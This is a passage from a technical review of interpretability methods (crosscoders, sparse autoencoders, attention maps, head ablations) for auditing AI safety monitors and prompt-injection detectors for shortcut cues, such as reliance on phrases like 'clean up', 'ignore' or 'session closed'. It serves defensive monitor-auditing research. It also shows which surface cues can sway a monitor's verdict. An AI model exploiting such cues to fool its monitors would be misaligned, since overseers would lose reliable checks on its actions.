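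Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used this method on models trained on maths problems with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning created many features nearly exclusive to the trained model. GRPO created few and mostly changed the importance of existing ones. The features most specific to the GRPO model also kept changing between checkpoints until late in training, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss some of these changes.

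If monitors behave the same way, a search for new features could miss a shortcut. The starting model already represents "clean up", and training may only make later layers respond to it more strongly. Such a feature could keep a share of 0.5 while its effect on the verdict grows. The developer should therefore run the replacement test on both models and rank features by how much their effect increased.

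Shi and colleagues tested whether their features affected the models' answers, but didn't report a comparison with random features. They selected questions that the GRPO model answered correctly and the base model didn't. Zeroing 50 features in a 4-billion-parameter GRPO model made it fail on 14–46% of these questions, and amplifying the same features in the base model made it answer 21–38% correctly. Because the base model had failed on every selected question, any disturbance could raise its score but not lower it. On OpenBookQA's four-option questions, random guessing would have given about 25% correct answers, compared with 36.3% after amplification.

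*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning for tool use. Amplifying one feature raised the share of prompts with a correct tool choice by 65 percentage points. This was the best result from many settings, measured on only 40 prompts, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on new prompts. The strongest features specific to the trained model mostly detected parts of the tool-call template. A monitor would probably also develop features for its required output format, and a similar comparison would find these even though they aren't cues for the verdict.

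A control monitor, trained the same way but on data where "clean up" is uninformative, helps to separate features tied to the phrase from those tied to the layout. The control still learns the layout, but its training doesn't reward relying on the phrase. A feature whose effect grows in the original monitor but not in the control is therefore a much better candidate for the shortcut.

Another way to find features is to sort rollouts by reward and look for what separates them, but the resulting features can reflect a confound. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) found features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad but mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer alone predicted the class with an AUROC of 0.70.

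The choice of crosscoder also affects what a developer can find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Its own method found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten, while an older method found one in only six. If a developer finds no strengthened cue, the monitor may still have one that the method couldn't detect.

### How far to trust attention maps and SAE features

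If an attention map shows that a prompt-injection detector such as InjecGuard attends strongly to the word "ignore", that is a reason to test the word. The map doesn't show what the model did with the information, or whether later layers discarded it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) cites earlier evidence that other methods for assigning importance to input words also have limits, since their success at finding planted cues varies with the type of cue and the method's settings.

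Interventions on attention heads are more informative than maps. Alam disabled several sets of heads selected for bias, and none of these interventions reduced biased answers. Disabling heads selected for the opposite behaviour, however, reliably eliminated the model's refusals. Because the test could detect a real effect, its null result for the bias heads is more credible.

The labels of SAE features are often vague or wrong. Shportko and colleagues had a language model explain ten leading features and then use each explanation to recognise matching texts. Only four explanations reached the researchers' threshold of 80% accuracy, and two did no better than guessing. SAE features can also lose information that the activations contain. On left-out sources, the Llama classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* had an AUROC of 0.838 with SAE features and 0.912 with the raw activations.

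Other results favor SAE features. With Gemma-3-27B, the SAE classifier was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3%. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a guardrail built on SAE features, reports that its highest-scoring features tend to detect specific kinds of unsafe content, such as violence or privacy violations, rather than generic keywords. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) provides stronger evidence because its result comes from an intervention. Changing one safety feature shifted the scores of safety-related responses and left others largely unchanged.

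The SAE itself can also change the model's behavior during the test. When Shportko and colleagues passed the trained model's activations through their crosscoders without amplifying anything, its share of correct tool choices rose from 19% to an average of 50%. A developer who compared an edited run with the untouched monitor could mistake such a change for the effect of editing the feature. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the feature's contribution and keeping the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

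The monitor may still rely on a cue even if deleting a feature that responds to it has no effect. For example, if three features respond to "clean up", deleting one may change nothing because the other two remain. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* repeats its search after removing the neurons it has found, to expose such backups. A developer can do the same with features, then test the cue in transcripts. If a suspicious feature responds to the line "session closed", adding and removing that line in fresh transcripts tests the monitor's reliance on it directly, whether or not the SAE has split the cue correctly.
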